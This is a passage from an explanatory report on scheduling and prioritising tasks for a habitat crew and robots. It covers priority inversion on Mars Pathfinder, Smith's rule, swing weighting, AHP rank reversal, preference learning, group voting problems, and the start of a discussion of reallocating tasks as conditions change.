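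Earliest-deadline-first also has a weakness, because it ignores how important each task is. If the battery check begins to take 5 hours instead of 4, the load exceeds 100% and something has to be late. The fixed ranking would always delay the battery check. Under earliest-deadline-first, Buttazzo explains, all the tasks begin to behave as if they recurred less often. That may be acceptable for two routine jobs, but not if one of them keeps the air breathable.

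### Shared resources

A ranking can also fail when a low-priority task is using something that a more important task needs. Engineers call this priority inversion. It caused the computer on NASA's Mars Pathfinder spacecraft to start resetting a few days after its landing on 4 July 1997. Reeves (1997), who led the mission's software team, describes the fault in *What really happened on Mars?*

The spacecraft had one processor, which ran tasks by fixed priority. The spacecraft exchanged data with its instruments over a shared connection eight times a second. A scheduling task, near the top of the ranking, prepared each exchange, and a distribution task just below it passed on the results. The weather task ranked much lower. The weather and distribution tasks both used a list protected by a software lock, which let only one task use it at a time.

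1. The weather task locked the list.
2. Before it could release the lock, tasks of middling priority interrupted it.
3. The distribution task started, needed the same list and had to wait.
4. The middling tasks went on running, so the weather task could not finish and release the lock.
5. The scheduling task started its next cycle, found that the distribution task had not finished, and declared an error that reset the computer.

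The medium-priority tasks in effect went ahead of the distribution task, although no one had ranked them above it. Each reset cancelled the rest of that day's commands from Earth. Jones (1997) had earlier written in *What really happened on Mars Rover Pathfinder* that each reset lost data, but according to Reeves the spacecraft kept everything it had already collected.

Reeves's team reproduced the fault on Earth in less than 18 hours. It occurred only when the spacecraft was collecting weather data and the medium-priority tasks were busy. Science on Mars was going so well that the load exceeded the heaviest they had tested. The team had seen the fault before landing but could not reproduce it then, and gave it a low priority while they worked on the landing software. Reeves defends that choice because the spacecraft could recover from resets.

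Engineers fixed the fault by switching on priority inheritance, which the maker of the operating system had left off to improve performance. Sha, Rajkumar and Lehoczky had analysed the method in *Priority Inheritance Protocols* (1990). A task that holds a resource needed by a more important task takes on that task's priority until it releases the resource. On Pathfinder, the weather task would briefly outrank the medium-priority tasks, finish with the list and return to its original priority.

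Suppose the scientist in the habitat is using the only torque wrench to open a sample container and needs it for another ten minutes. The engineer needs the wrench for the scrubber. The scientist is then called away to help with a two-hour battery inspection, which ranks above her sample. Under the fixed ranking, the scrubber waits for two hours and ten minutes. Under priority inheritance, opening the container temporarily ranks as high as the scrubber, so she finishes it before the inspection and the engineer has the wrench in ten minutes.

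A simpler rule would be never to interrupt someone who is using a shared tool. Sha and colleagues consider the computer equivalent suitable only for very short uses, because it also delays urgent tasks that don't need the tool. With inheritance, if three less important tasks use the four locks that can block a task, that task waits for at most three periods of locked use. But these waits can form a chain, and two tasks can still block each other permanently when each holds a lock the other needs. Sha and colleagues propose a stricter version, the priority ceiling protocol, which prevents such deadlocks and limits the wait to one period of locked use.

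### Tasks that unlock other tasks

Suppose some crates block the panel in front of the scrubber. Moving them takes an hour, and nobody minds how long they stay there, so their delay cost is zero. The repair takes 3 hours with a delay cost of 12 an hour, and the battery inspection takes 2 hours with a delay cost of 4 an hour. By Smith's rule the repair comes first, the inspection second and the crates last. But the engineer can't start the repair until the crates are moved, so she does the inspection, the next available task on the list. The total cost is 4 × 2 + 12 × 6 = 80. If she moves the crates first, then repairs the scrubber and then inspects the batteries, the total cost is 12 × 4 + 4 × 6 = 72.

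Scoring the crates and the repair together solves this small problem. As one four-hour job with a delay cost of 12, they have a ratio of 3, higher than the inspection's 2. Lenstra and Shmoys describe methods that extend Smith's rule to certain patterns of precedence. But with arbitrary precedence the problem is NP-hard, so no known method always finds the best order quickly for long lists, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists.

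The same difficulty arises when an important task is not yet available. Suppose the robot can start a five-hour survey, which has a delay cost of 1 an hour and can't be interrupted. A one-hour job with a delay cost of 10 an hour will become available in an hour. If the robot starts the survey now, the total cost, counting delay from now, is 1 × 5 + 10 × 6 = 65. If it waits an hour, does the urgent job and then does the survey, the cost is 10 × 2 + 1 × 7 = 27. A ranking of the tasks available now contains only the survey, so a robot that follows it will start the survey immediately.

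### Tasks that overlap

So far each task has had its own value, and only the timing has been difficult. Sometimes, though, a task's value depends on which other tasks the crew does. Suppose the crew has time for only two of three new tasks. Task A measures the voltage of every battery cell, task B scans the same cells for heat, and task C analyses a sample.

| Tasks done | Value |
|---|---|
| A alone | 10 |
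| B alone | 9 |
| C alone | 5 |
| A and B | 11 |
| A and C | 15 |
| B and C | 14 |

Tasks A and B rank highest, but together they are worth only 11 because they are substitutes that find nearly the same faults. The best pair is A and C. Better estimates would not help, since the individual values in the table are already exact. No fixed order of B and C is always right, because B is worth more than C if the crew can do only one of them, but less than C once A is done. Scores fail for a related reason when several agents need the same person's attention, because answering one agent makes the others wait.

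Here the crew could fix this by recalculating the values after each choice. They would pick A first, see that B would now add only 1 and C would add 5, and pick C. Recalculating does not always find the best combination, however. Suppose four hours remain, a three-hour task is worth 9, and two separate two-hour tasks are worth 5 each. The three-hour task has the highest value per hour, but it leaves too little time for either of the others, which are worth 10 together.

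Picking the highest-scoring option at each step finds the best set under certain conditions. If the values of tasks add up and the crew can do any two of them, the two highest-scoring tasks are the best pair. Scully and Terenin describe another case, in which each option is a link in a network and the aim is to connect everything without creating a loop. A crew laying cables between modules could build the most valuable network of this kind by repeatedly adding the most valuable link that doesn't close a loop. If the value of each link is uncertain, the crew can use the Gittins index in place of known values.

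### Strict tiers

Mission rules often rank goals as well as tasks, such as safety first, equipment second and science third. If the ranking is strict, any gain on a higher goal outweighs any loss on a lower one. Economists call this a lexicographic order because it works like a dictionary, where the second letter matters only among words with the same first letter.

Suppose one plan restores the scrubber in 180 minutes and lets the sample spoil, while another takes 181 minutes and saves it. The air will remain safe for ten hours either way. If the safety goal is to restore the scrubber as soon as possible, strict tiers require the crew to lose the sample to save one minute, even if the estimates could easily be wrong by half an hour. When a goal is measured in small increments, exact ties are rare, so the goals below it almost never affect the decision.

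A result about Smith's rule shows how much information a strict tier can discard. *An FPTAS of Minimizing Total Weighted Completion Time on Single Machine* (2017) considers a list on which one task must take a set position. If the penalty for delaying that task grows without limit, the tasks placed before it should be the shortest, however large the penalties for delaying the others. Suppose the robot must finish charging before the scrubber repair, and the crew has time for exactly one task first. Under a strict tier for the repair, the crew would do 29 minutes of tidying rather than spend 30 minutes preparing someone's medicine.

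One way to test a strict tier is to work out the trade-off it implies. If the crew counts repair time in whole minutes and values all its science at 1,000 points, the tier is equivalent to valuing each minute at more than 1,000 points. Few crews would accept that trade-off when the air is safe, though they might well accept it when the air is about to become dangerous.

Strict tiers are attractive because no number of small benefits can justify endangering someone. A crew can keep much of this protection by turning the top goal into a requirement. For example, any plan that restores the scrubber within four hours would be acceptable, and scientific value would determine the choice among acceptable plans. But a plan that takes four hours and one minute would fail, however good it is otherwise. The cutoff is easier to defend when it is based on a physical limit, such as the time at which carbon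 dioxide becomes harmful, with a margin for error.

### The case for a fixed ranking

Fixed rankings are common. Buttazzo found in 2005 that most commercial operating systems for time-critical work used a limited set of fixed priority levels, and that only a few research systems had built-in support for earliest-deadline-first scheduling.

Some of the usual arguments for fixed priorities are weak. Engineers often claimed that fixed priorities involve less overhead, and earliest-deadline-first does need a new deadline for each round of a task. But in Buttazzo's simulations fixed priorities caused more interruptions than earliest-deadline-first, especially under heavy load, because frequent tasks always interrupt infrequent ones. Interruptions take processor time, and they would probably take more of a person's time, since she has to remember where she left off.

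The better arguments for a fixed ranking concern people. A short ranking fits on a card, and a crew member can follow it in smoke or darkness, when nobody has time to estimate how much harm each delay would do. A robot can apply it without a connection to the scheduling program or to Earth. After an incident, an investigator can check a decision using only the ranking and a record of which tasks were waiting, whereas checking a score means reconstructing every estimate behind it. The crew can also learn the ranking through drills until they all expect the same thing to happen next.

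A fixed ranking can also be simple to test in advance. Liu and Layland proved that a recurring task waits longest when it becomes ready to run at the same time as every task ranked above it. If each task meets its deadline in that case, it always will, provided their other assumptions hold, so an engineer doesn't need to check any others.

A ranking lets the crew predict which task comes next, but not when each will finish. The course notes *Real Time Systems* give an example in which shortening one task makes another miss its deadline. This could happen with a robot that cannot interrupt a task once it has started. Suppose the robot first has to carry samples, which should take three hours. It also has a one-hour downlink, which can start at hour 3 and must end by hour 5, and a four-hour survey, which ranks last. If the carrying takes three hours as planned, the robot goes straight to the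 downlink. If it takes only two, the survey is the only task available, so the robot starts it, is busy until hour 6, and misses the downlink deadline.

Drills have a similar limit, since they prepare a crew only for the combinations it practises. Reeves's team believed in testing the same software they flew, but the fault still appeared in a combination of conditions they had not tested.

### Protected tasks above a flexible remainder

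A crew can use different methods for different parts of its task list. Liu and Layland examined a mixed scheme in which a few frequent tasks have fixed priority and the rest run in the remaining time, earliest deadline first. They studied it because the hardware of the time handled interrupts by fixed priority, while software could easily reorder the slower tasks.

In their example, three tasks recur every 3, 4 and 5 units of time respectively, and the first two take 1 unit each. The table shows how long the third can take without any task missing a deadline.

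| Method | Longest third task | Total load |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed priority for all three | 1 | 78.3% |
| Fixed priority for the most frequent only | 2 | 98.3% |
| Earliest deadline first for all three | about 2.08 | 100% |

Protecting one task only slightly reduces the load that can be scheduled here, and Liu and Layland concluded that the mixed scheme keeps most of the benefit of flexible scheduling. They had no general formula for how much load the mixed scheme can carry, so a different set of tasks must be checked separately.

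Liu and Layland protected the task that recurs most often. A habitat would need a different calculation because it would choose its protected tasks by importance, and emergencies are neither frequent nor regular. A short fixed list might put fire first, loss of pressure second and unsafe air third. The scheduling program could then order the remaining work by deadline or by Smith's rule, and recalculate when a task becomes available or its value changes.

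The protected list has to stay short because all other work must fit into the remaining time. If protected tasks can take up a third of the crew's time, the crew can't safely promise more than two-thirds to other work. A task should also leave the list once the danger has passed. When the air is safe again, replacing the scrubber's spare filter is ordinary maintenance and shouldn't go ahead of everything else just because it concerns the scrubber.

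The two parts of the list also need a rule for shared equipment. A robot doing a low-ranked cargo job could block the corridor needed for a fire drill, and the fixed list alone wouldn't make it move. With priority inheritance, clearing the corridor would take on the fire drill's priority until the way was open, and the robot could then return to its cargo.

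## How can a crew's priorities be found out and combined?

A crew using Smith's rule needs to know how much delaying each task matters, and a crew using a short protected list needs to agree on what belongs on it. Some of this is factual, such as how soon the air will become unsafe. The rest, such as how much battery risk a sample is worth, can't be measured and depends on what the crew cares about. Preference elicitation means finding out, by questions or observation, what people want done first and what they would give up for it. Some methods use numbers that people provide, others use simple choices, and one relies almost entirely on what people did in the past.

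### Ranking and rating

The simplest way to find out people's priorities is to ask them to put the tasks in order. According to the Government Analysis Function's *An Introductory Guide to Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis (MCDA)* (2024), a handbook for British civil servants, people tend to give the same order when asked again, but their direct numerical ratings are much less repeatable. The handbook's easiest remedy is to ask for the order first, then have each person score the last task 0, the first task 100 and the others in between.

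Suppose the scientist gives the scrubber 100, the batteries 70, the sample 40 and the downlink 0. As with temperatures in Celsius, only the differences between the scores are meaningful. She sees the same gap between the sample and the batteries as between the batteries and the scrubber. The 0 means only that the downlink comes last of these four, and it could still be worth doing.

A scheduler can easily misuse such ratings. Smith's rule divides the harm done by each hour of delay by the task's duration. If a scheduler divides these ratings by duration instead, the downlink always comes last, even if it takes one minute, because its rating is zero. To measure the harm from delay, the question must define zero as "waiting does no harm". The scientist would then have to say how many times worse an hour's delay is for one task than for another.

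Ratings also mix two judgements. When the engineer gives the battery inspection 70, her colleagues can't tell whether she thinks a fault is likely or would be very bad. The Government Analysis Function separates these judgements by asking subject matter experts how well each option performs and "decision stakeholders" what they prefer, though one person may do both.

### Swing weighting

Plans usually differ on several criteria, so the standard way to compare them is to score each plan from 0 to 100 on every criterion, multiply each score by the criterion's weight, and add the results. The weights can come from swing weighting, in which people say how much they value the move from the worst level of each criterion to the best.

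Suppose the possible plans for tomorrow leave between 4 and 10 hours of safe air in reserve and allow between 0 and 5 sample analyses. The crew imagines a plan with 4 hours and no samples, and decides which of the two it would raise to its best level first. It chooses the air and gives the swing from 4 to 10 hours 100 points. It then gives 40 points to the swing from 0 to 5 samples. Dividing each score by the total of 140 gives weights of 0.71 for air and 0.29 for samples.

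| Plan | Air reserve | Samples | Air score | Sample score | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 10 hours | 1 | 100 | 20 | 77 |
| Y | 8.5 hours | 5 | 75 | 100 | **82** |

The crew then rules out every plan with less than 8.5 hours of air in reserve. Air scores now run from 0 at 8.5 hours to 100 at 10 hours, a quarter of the old range. If each hour is equally valuable, the new range is worth 25, compared with 100 for the old one, and the weights become 0.38 for air and 0.62 for samples. Plan Y still wins, by 62 to 51. If the crew keeps the old weights on the new scale, plan X wins by 77 to 29, even though neither the plans nor anyone's preferences have changed.

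The typical error is to ask which criterion is more important without considering the swings. People then give safety a very high weight even when the safest and least safe plans hardly differ. Parnell and Trainor (2009), in *Using the Swing Weight Matrix to Weight Multiple Objectives*, report that students who say they understand swing weights still go back to importance for measures they think they know well. Parnell and Trainor's remedy is a grid, with importance along the top and the size of the range down the side. A criterion that is more important and varies more must get a higher weight, but a very important criterion that barely varies need not get a higher weight than a moderately important one that varies a lot. Analysts used the grid in a study of about 100 US Army bases that informed decisions about closures, and three experienced analysts needed several hours just to define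 its two dimensions.

The first hours of reserve air matter most, so it is probably wrong to assume that each hour is equally valuable. The Government Analysis Function recommends finding the halfway point in value. If the crew values the step from 4 to 6 hours as much as the step from 6 to 10, 6 hours scores 50. Asking the same question about each half gives the hours that score 25 and 75.

Troffaes and Sahlin object that swing weighting requires people to have complete preferences, and they generalise it so that people can give upper and lower bounds on the weights. These bounds are often enough to choose between plans. With the air swing at 100 and the original ranges, plan Y beats plan X whenever the sample swing is worth more than about 31. A crew that can say only that the sample swing is worth between 35 and 60 can therefore choose Y. A range of 20 to 60 includes values below that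 threshold, so the crew would need to be asked another question.

### Pairwise comparison

In Thomas Saaty's analytic hierarchy process (AHP), people compare two things at a time and say how many times more important one is, usually on a scale from 1 to 9. Suppose the commander judges task A to be 3 times as important as B, B twice as important as C, and A 4 times as important as C. Each task's weight is calculated by multiplying the judgements in its row of the comparison table, taking the cube root (because there are three tasks), and dividing by the sum of the three roots.

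| | Against A | Against B | Against C | Cube root of product | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 3 | 4 | 2.29 | 0.63 |
| B | 1/3 | 1 | 2 | 0.87 | 0.24 |
| C | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.14 |

The three answers don't quite agree, since 3 × 2 is 6 and the commander said 4. AHP measures the disagreement in three steps:

1. Multiply each judgement in a row by the weight of the task it refers to, add these up, and divide by the row's own weight. Here every row gives about 3.018. Perfectly consistent answers would give exactly 3, the number of tasks.
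2. Divide the excess by the number of tasks minus one: 0.018 ÷ 2 = 0.009.
3. Divide by the average result for random answers, about 0.58 for three tasks. This gives a consistency ratio of about 0.02.

Analysts conventionally accept a ratio of up to 0.10. A low ratio shows only that the answers are consistent with each other, and a commander who has misunderstood the battery risk can still give consistent answers. The method also takes time, because comparing every pair of 20 tasks requires 190 questions.

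A more serious objection is rank reversal. Suppose the robot can spend a free afternoon on either a sample scan or an inspection of one battery bank, and the crew gives safety and science equal weight. The crew judges the inspection 4 times as good for safety and the scan 3 times as good for science. In its original form, AHP turns these judgments into shares that add up to 1 for each criterion. The scan gets 0.2 for safety and 0.75 for science, an average of 0.475. The inspection gets 0.8 and 0.25, an average of 0.525, so it ranks first.

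Then the engineer adds a second battery bank to the list, and its inspection is just as useful as the first. The two inspections now share the credit that one had, so each drops to 0.322, while the scan drops only to 0.356 and takes first place. Belton and Gear pointed out in 1983 that adding a copy can change the ranking in this way. *Explaining and Rectifying AHP Reversals* notes that removing a criterion on which all the options are equal can also do so. Dyer (1990), in *Remarks on the Analytic Hierarchy Process*, concluded that AHP's rankings are arbitrary.

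In *Addressing Criticisms of the AHP*, Saaty, Vargas and Whitaker (2009) reply that ranks can change when people measure options relative to each other, and that AHP's "ideal mode" preserves rank. This mode divides each score by the best score on that criterion instead of by the total. The inspection then leads the scan by 0.667 to 0.625, with or without the copy. But if the crew adds a scrubber repair that is twice as good for safety as the inspection and useless for science, the inspection's safety score halves and the scan overtakes it by 0.563 to 0.417.

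This repeats the mistake with the air reserve, because the new option widened the range for safety but the weights stayed the same. Making safety count twice as much as science, to match the wider range, puts the inspection back ahead by 0.444 to 0.417. *Explaining and Rectifying AHP Reversals* (2004) also proposes linking the weights to how the scores are scaled. So AHP's critics are right about the usual procedure, but a crew that updates its weights can still use pairwise questions.

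### Choices without numbers

It is easier to say which of two tasks should come first than to say by how much. The Bradley–Terry model turns such choices into numbers. Each task *i* has a strength *s(i)*, and the probability that someone prefers *i* to *j* is

*e*^*s(i)* ÷ (*e*^*s(i)* + *e*^*s(j)*).

The odds in favour of *i* are therefore *e* to the power of the difference in strengths. If the crew prefers the battery inspection to the sample in 3 of 4 comparisons, the odds are 3 to 1 and the inspection's strength is higher by ln 3, or about 1.10. If the sample's strength exceeds the downlink's by the same amount, the model predicts odds of 9 to 1 for the inspection over the downlink, even if nobody has compared those two.

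Four answers are weak evidence, because someone choosing at random would favour the inspection at least three times in 31% of cases. If the crew picks it all four times, the best-fitting lead is infinite. The lead measures how reliably people make the same choice, and the typical error is to read it as the size of the benefit. If everyone slightly prefers the inspection, they will choose it every time, just as they would if skipping it were fatal.

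A scheduler that can ask the crew only a few questions should ask those whose answers would prevent the most loss on average. Suppose it is 60% sure that the crew prefers the inspection to the scan, and a wrong choice would waste 10 points of value. If it chooses the inspection without asking, it loses 4 points on average. A question that reveals the right answer is therefore worth 4 points, and the scheduler should ask it if interrupting someone would lose less value than that. On another pair of tasks, the scheduler may have no idea which one the crew prefers, but a wrong choice would waste only 2 points. Asking about that pair is worth only 1 point, even though the scheduler is less sure of the answer. A question is worth nothing if no answer would change what the scheduler does.

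*Optimal Interactive Learning on the Job via Facility Location Planning* (Vats, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) presents a planner called COIL. For each object to be put away, the robot can use a skill it already has, ask a person to teach it a new one, ask where the person wants the object, or ask the person to do the job. Deciding what to learn resembles deciding where to open warehouses, because teaching a skill takes a lot of effort at first but the skill can serve many later tasks.

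In the simulations, the robot receives a penalty of 10 for each object it handles, 20 for each question about preferences, and 100 for each object it puts in the wrong place. If the robot has the necessary skill and two places are equally likely to be right, acting at once brings an average penalty of 10 + 0.5 × 100 = 60, while asking first brings 20 + 10 = 30. If the robot is already 90% sure, the average penalty for acting at once is only 20, so it should not ask.

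Vats and colleagues also tested COIL on a real robot sorting 20 objects at a time from a conveyor belt. In four runs it asked about preferences 1.5 times on average, at a total cost of 870. A planner that asked whenever its confidence fell below a threshold asked 14 times, at a cost of 1,075. In a fifth run, reported separately, the robot failed to learn how to handle a mug and the cost rose to 1,280. In one of the simulations, all the methods had the same total cost when the cost of teaching was set low. The researchers assigned all these costs, so the savings would differ for a person who minds questions less or teaching more. COIL also has to know the full set of tasks in advance, and assumes that preferences don't change.

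### Preferences that depend on something else

People sometimes won't say which of two things they prefer because "it depends". The Government Analysis Function warns analysts not to ignore this answer, because adding up weighted scores is valid only when the trade-off between two criteria doesn't depend on a third. In the earlier example of overlapping tasks, no single pair of weights can express the crew's priorities, because a heat scan of the batteries was worth more than a sample analysis unless the crew had already measured the voltage of every cell.

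*CP-nets* (Boutilier, Brafman and colleagues, 2011) describes a way to record preferences without numbers. For each feature of an outcome, a person says which other features affect their preference, then ranks the feature's possible values for every combination of those other features' values. Each ranking applies *ceteris paribus*, or with everything else equal. The result is a conditional preference network, or CP-net, with a small table for each feature.

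In their first example, a diner prefers fish soup to vegetable soup, white wine with fish soup, and red wine with vegetable soup. These three statements rank all four dinners:

1. fish soup with white wine
2. fish soup with red wine
3. vegetable soup with red wine
4. vegetable soup with white wine

The middle two outcomes are in that order because they differ only in the soup. Ten yes-or-no features would give 1,024 outcomes, far too many for anyone to rank directly, but a CP-net might need only a few dozen statements.

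Preferences stated "all else equal" don't settle trade-offs, though people often expect them to. Suppose the commander would rather have the batteries inspected today than tomorrow, and would also rather have the sample analysed today than tomorrow. Doing both today is best and doing neither is worst. If there is time for only one, these preferences don't determine which, because each assumes that the timing of the other task stays the same. The commander also has to state which task she would rather have done today if she can't have both.

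Wells's MIT master's thesis, *Using Qualitative Preferences to Guide Schedule Optimization* (2023), applies *ceteris paribus* ("all else being equal") statements to teams of people, robots and computers. A machine may have difficulty planning from priorities written in ordinary language, while people have difficulty seeing the pattern in purely numerical ones. Each may then produce a plan that looks best only to its own side. Wells proposes that both people and machines can use *ceteris paribus* statements.

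Wells's software converts the statements into a utility function, which gives each outcome a number, and searches for the schedule with the highest utility. It can then show which preferences distinguish the good plans, find assumptions that another statement could replace, and suggest preferences to add or relax. Finding the assumptions may be the most useful of these functions, because a utility function has to rank the commander's two half-finished days even though she never did, and she may not notice that the software has filled in a ranking for her.

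Including preferences also makes planning slower. The people planning work for NASA's Mars Exploration Rovers needed their software to respond quickly, so *Mission Operations Planning with Preferences* (Bresina, Khatib and McGann, 2006) compared methods that don't search every possibility.

### Learning from past choices

Experts often can't explain how they decide what to do next, but they can usually say which facts they look at. *Human-Machine Collaborative Optimization via Apprenticeship Scheduling* (Gombolay, Jensen and colleagues, 2018) describes a method that learns a priority rule from those facts and the experts' past schedules.

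Suppose the engineer has four tasks waiting and starts the scrubber repair. Her choice shows that she put the repair ahead of each of the other three tasks, but not how she would order those three. The program records the differences between the repair and each of the other tasks in deadline, duration, required tools and so on. It labels these three sets of differences "chosen first" and the same differences in reverse "not chosen first", so one decision supplies six examples. Each example also includes facts about the whole situation, such as how many people are idle.

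A standard classifier learns from these examples to predict which of two tasks should go first. The program compares each waiting task with all the others and picks the one that comes out ahead most often. A second classifier predicts whether to start that task now or wait. In the earlier example, a robot following a ranking started a five-hour survey just before an urgent job arrived. The second classifier could help in such a situation if the experts had waited in similar cases.

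When trained on 15 artificial schedules, the program chose the right action up to 95% of the time. It also worked when demonstrators made the wrong choice up to 20% of the time. After training on 15 perfect schedules for defending ships against missiles, it outperformed the average human expert in a statistically significant share of scenarios. In a Boston hospital, nurses and doctors accepted 90% of its high-quality recommendations about rooms, staff and equipment. That figure doesn't measure overall accuracy because it excludes the program's other recommendations.

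Past choices can also mislead. The engineer may have started with the batteries because the scientist had the torque wrench, and if nobody recorded that, the program learns that she prefers to start with them. The program would also copy a bad habit as readily as a good one. If the engineer always starts with the batteries and the scientist always starts with the sample, a program trained on both might learn a compromise that suits neither of them.

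*Interpretable and Personalized Apprenticeship Scheduling* (2019) deals with demonstrators who differ. Its experiments use 150 schedules for training and 100 unseen demonstrators for testing. One method it compares sorts the demonstrations into three clusters and trains a separate neural network on each. This method would help only if a new crew member resembled one of the clusters.

### Turning spoken requests into costs

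A crew member can also say what she wants. In *Dynamic Human-Robot Role Allocation through Entropy-Based Monitoring and LLM Reasoning*, Merlo, Lagomarsino and colleagues (2026) use a language model to convert spoken requests into costs for a robot. The robot's cost for a task is 0.01 if the person wants the robot to do it, 100 if she wants to do it herself, and 1 if she has expressed no preference.

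The program multiplies this cost by several others, and the robot does the task with the lowest positive result. A task that the robot can't do, that someone has finished, or that must wait for another task has a cost of 0, so the robot won't do it, whatever the person asked for. If several tasks are otherwise equal, the robot does the one farthest from the person's hand. If the person puts a piece in the wrong place, correcting it has a cost of 0.001, so the robot does that first.

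Merlo and colleagues chose multiplication because it avoids having to tune weights, but the result still depends on the range of each factor. The distance cost is one divided by the distance from the hand, rescaled so that the highest is 1. If a requested task is half a metre away and an unrequested one is 60 metres away, their combined costs are 0.01 and about 0.008, so the robot chooses the distant, unrequested task. This can't happen on a tabletop, where no distance is 100 times another, but it could in a large habitat. The three preference levels also combine two requests that the earlier sections kept apart, so the person can't ask the robot to do the sample eventually without also moving it up the robot's list.

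Fourteen people, all students or staff at the Italian Institute of Technology, tested the method. They and the robot assembled two figures from 14 flat pieces. In one condition, participants placed any pieces they liked and told the robot what they wanted. In the other, a screen assigned pieces to both the participant and the robot.

Twelve of the 14 preferred the first condition, one preferred the second and one had no preference. With spoken requests, participants found the robot's actions clearer and more predictable, felt less frustrated and finished sooner. The language model interpreted every request correctly. But participants also gained the freedom to choose their own pieces, so the study can't show how much the spoken requests contributed. They placed 8.7 pieces on average, compared with 7 in the other condition, which may explain some of the time saved. An experimenter had to identify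 the placed pieces by eye because the automatic tracking was too slow with so many objects.

The pieces differed in colour and shape, so requests were easy to match to tasks. A request like "Deal with the power problem" would be harder to match in a habitat with several battery banks. If the language model returns a number other than the three allowed, the program sets every preference to 1, so the request has no effect. The check doesn't catch a permitted number given to the wrong task. Showing the crew member the resulting order before the robot starts would let her correct it.

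### Why answers may be unstable

People often form a preference only when asked for it, but these methods assume to some degree that they already have preferences and just need to report them. The scientist may never have thought about how much battery risk she would accept to save a sample, so she works out an answer when asked. Psychologists call such preferences constructed, and the form of the question can influence them.

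In a series of experiments, Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic offered people two bets, one with a high chance of a small prize and the other with a low chance of a large one. Many people chose the first bet but put a higher price on the second. People seem to pay more attention to the size of the prize when they price a bet, and to the chance of winning when they choose between bets. Similarly, the engineer might choose the battery inspection over the sample, but give the sample more points when she rates them separately.

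The mistake about importance also makes answers unstable. Someone who says safety is ten times as important as science without knowing the ranges has to imagine them. She might think of a fire on Monday and a slightly dusty filter on Tuesday, and so give different weights for the same list of plans.

Constructed preferences can be good ones, since the scientist may have better reasons for her answer after a discussion than before. But a program should be careful about treating one answer as permanent, as COIL does. A crew can test its answers by asking about the same trade-off in two ways, and again on another day. Differences between the answers do no harm unless they lead to different plans, in which case the crew needs to discuss them.

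### When the crew disagrees

Even stable preferences can be hard to combine. Suppose the commander, the engineer and the scientist must choose what to do first this afternoon while the physician is asleep.

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commander | Downlink | Batteries | Sample |
| Engineer | Batteries | Sample | Downlink |
| Scientist | Sample | Downlink | Batteries |

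The three crew members prefer the downlink to the batteries, the batteries to the sample, and the sample to the downlink, each by two votes to one. This is a majority cycle, in which there is no clear majority ranking even though each person has a clear ranking. Whichever task the crew picks, two of the three people would prefer the same alternative.

If the crew votes on two tasks and then votes between the winner and the third, the third task always wins. Whoever sets the order of the votes therefore decides the result, and in the habitat that could be the scheduling program. Pooling the answers in a Bradley–Terry model would not solve the problem. Each task wins three of its six comparisons, so the model gives all three the same strength, as if the crew were indifferent, although every member has a preference.

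Majority voting is not the only method with this kind of difficulty. Arrow's theorem, named after the economist Kenneth Arrow, is about rules that turn individual rankings into a group ranking. With at least three options and a finite group of at least two people, no such rule can meet all of these conditions:

- It produces a complete ranking without cycles for every possible combination of individual rankings, with ties allowed.
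- If everyone strictly prefers one option to another, so does the group.
- The group's order of any two options depends only on how each person orders those two.
- There is no dictator, meaning a person whose strict preferences always become the group's, whatever the others prefer.

Despite the theorem, majority voting produces no cycles if the number of voters is odd, the tasks fall along a single line, such as from most to least cautious, and each person prefers tasks closer to their own favourite point on that line. The theorem applies only to rules that use rankings alone. Adding up scores avoids it by using how strongly people feel, but that works only if one person's points mean the same as another's.

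Suppose each of the three divides 100 points among the tasks.

| | Commander | Engineer | Scientist | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Downlink | 50 | 15 | 10 | 75 |
| Batteries | 40 | 60 | 0 | 100 |
| Sample | 10 | 25 | 90 | **125** |

The sample wins because the scientist gave it 90 points. If she had given it 50, the downlink 30 and the batteries 20, the batteries would have won with 120. She may care that much about the sample, or she may have worked out that a moderate score would make it lose. Adding scores therefore works better when crew members trust each other, or when someone can ask them to explain their scores.

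A veto protects people from the outcomes they consider worst. But if each of the three may veto one task, the commander removes the sample, the engineer removes the downlink and the scientist removes the batteries. The crew is left with nothing to do, and delaying the tasks does its own harm. Vetoes are safer when only certain people have them, and only on stated grounds. For example, the engineer could be allowed to block any plan that leaves the batteries uninspected for more than two days. This turns her veto into a requirement, and other methods can then rank the plans that meet it.

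Weighting by role gives more influence to the person who knows most. If the engineer's points count double, the batteries win with 160 points, against 150 for the sample and 90 for the downlink. But her extra influence also applies to the sample, which she may know little about. It makes more sense to have her estimate the chance of a battery failure, and to ask the whole crew how bad a failure would be compared with losing the sample. The Government Analysis Function likewise suggests separate sessions for different groups of criteria, each with people who know that area. It often limits the weighting of criteria to people with a strategic view of the whole problem, which in the habitat might mean the commander, although the result also affects the others.

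Parnell and Trainor describe a procedure that combines adding scores with discussion. Each person divides 100 points among the criteria, taking account of their ranges, and those with unusual answers explain them. The group votes again until it agrees on an order for the criteria. Everyone then gives new weights that follow this order, and the group averages these and discusses any large differences. A persistent majority cycle could prevent agreement at the first stage, but discussion may remove it. In the habitat, the commander might put the downlink first only because she thinks the antenna will lose contact at four o'clock, and change her mind on learning that contact will last until six.

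If the group still disagrees about the weights, Parnell and Trainor record the disagreement and check whether it changes the best option, which it often doesn't. In the earlier example, plan Y beats plan X whether a crew member values the sample swing at 35 or at 60, so the crew can go ahead with plan Y without first agreeing on that value.

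## How should tasks be reassigned when conditions change?

Reallocation means changing who does a task, or when, after work has begun. Even a plan that reflects everyone's priorities can be out of date within an hour if the robot works more slowly than expected, a battery begins to overheat, or the commander needs the engineer elsewhere.

### Adaptive and adaptable systems

An adaptive system reassigns work itself when it detects certain conditions, while an adaptable system leaves reassignment to a person. Johnson (2025) treats who can change the allocation, and when, as a central design choice. The "adjustable autonomy" of Dorais and colleagues covers both kinds of system.

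Suppose the engineer is falling behind with the battery inspection. In an adaptive habitat, the scheduling program detects this and gives the remaining cells to the robot. This saves her the effort of reassigning them, but she may not know the robot has taken over until she reaches for a cabinet door and finds its arm already inside. In an adaptable habitat, she gives the cells to the robot herself. This keeps her informed, but she has to notice that she is overloaded and arrange the handover when she has the least attention to spare. As a compromise, the program can recommend the change and she can accept or reject it.

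### What sets off a change

*Triggering adaptive automation in naval command and control* lists five kinds of trigger: critical events, the operator's performance, the operator's physiology, models of the operator's thinking, and combinations of these. It also notes that some researchers prefer the word "adaptable" when operators start the change themselves because they feel overloaded. A missed deadline, which concerns the work more than the operator, can also act as a trigger, and any of these triggers can misfire.

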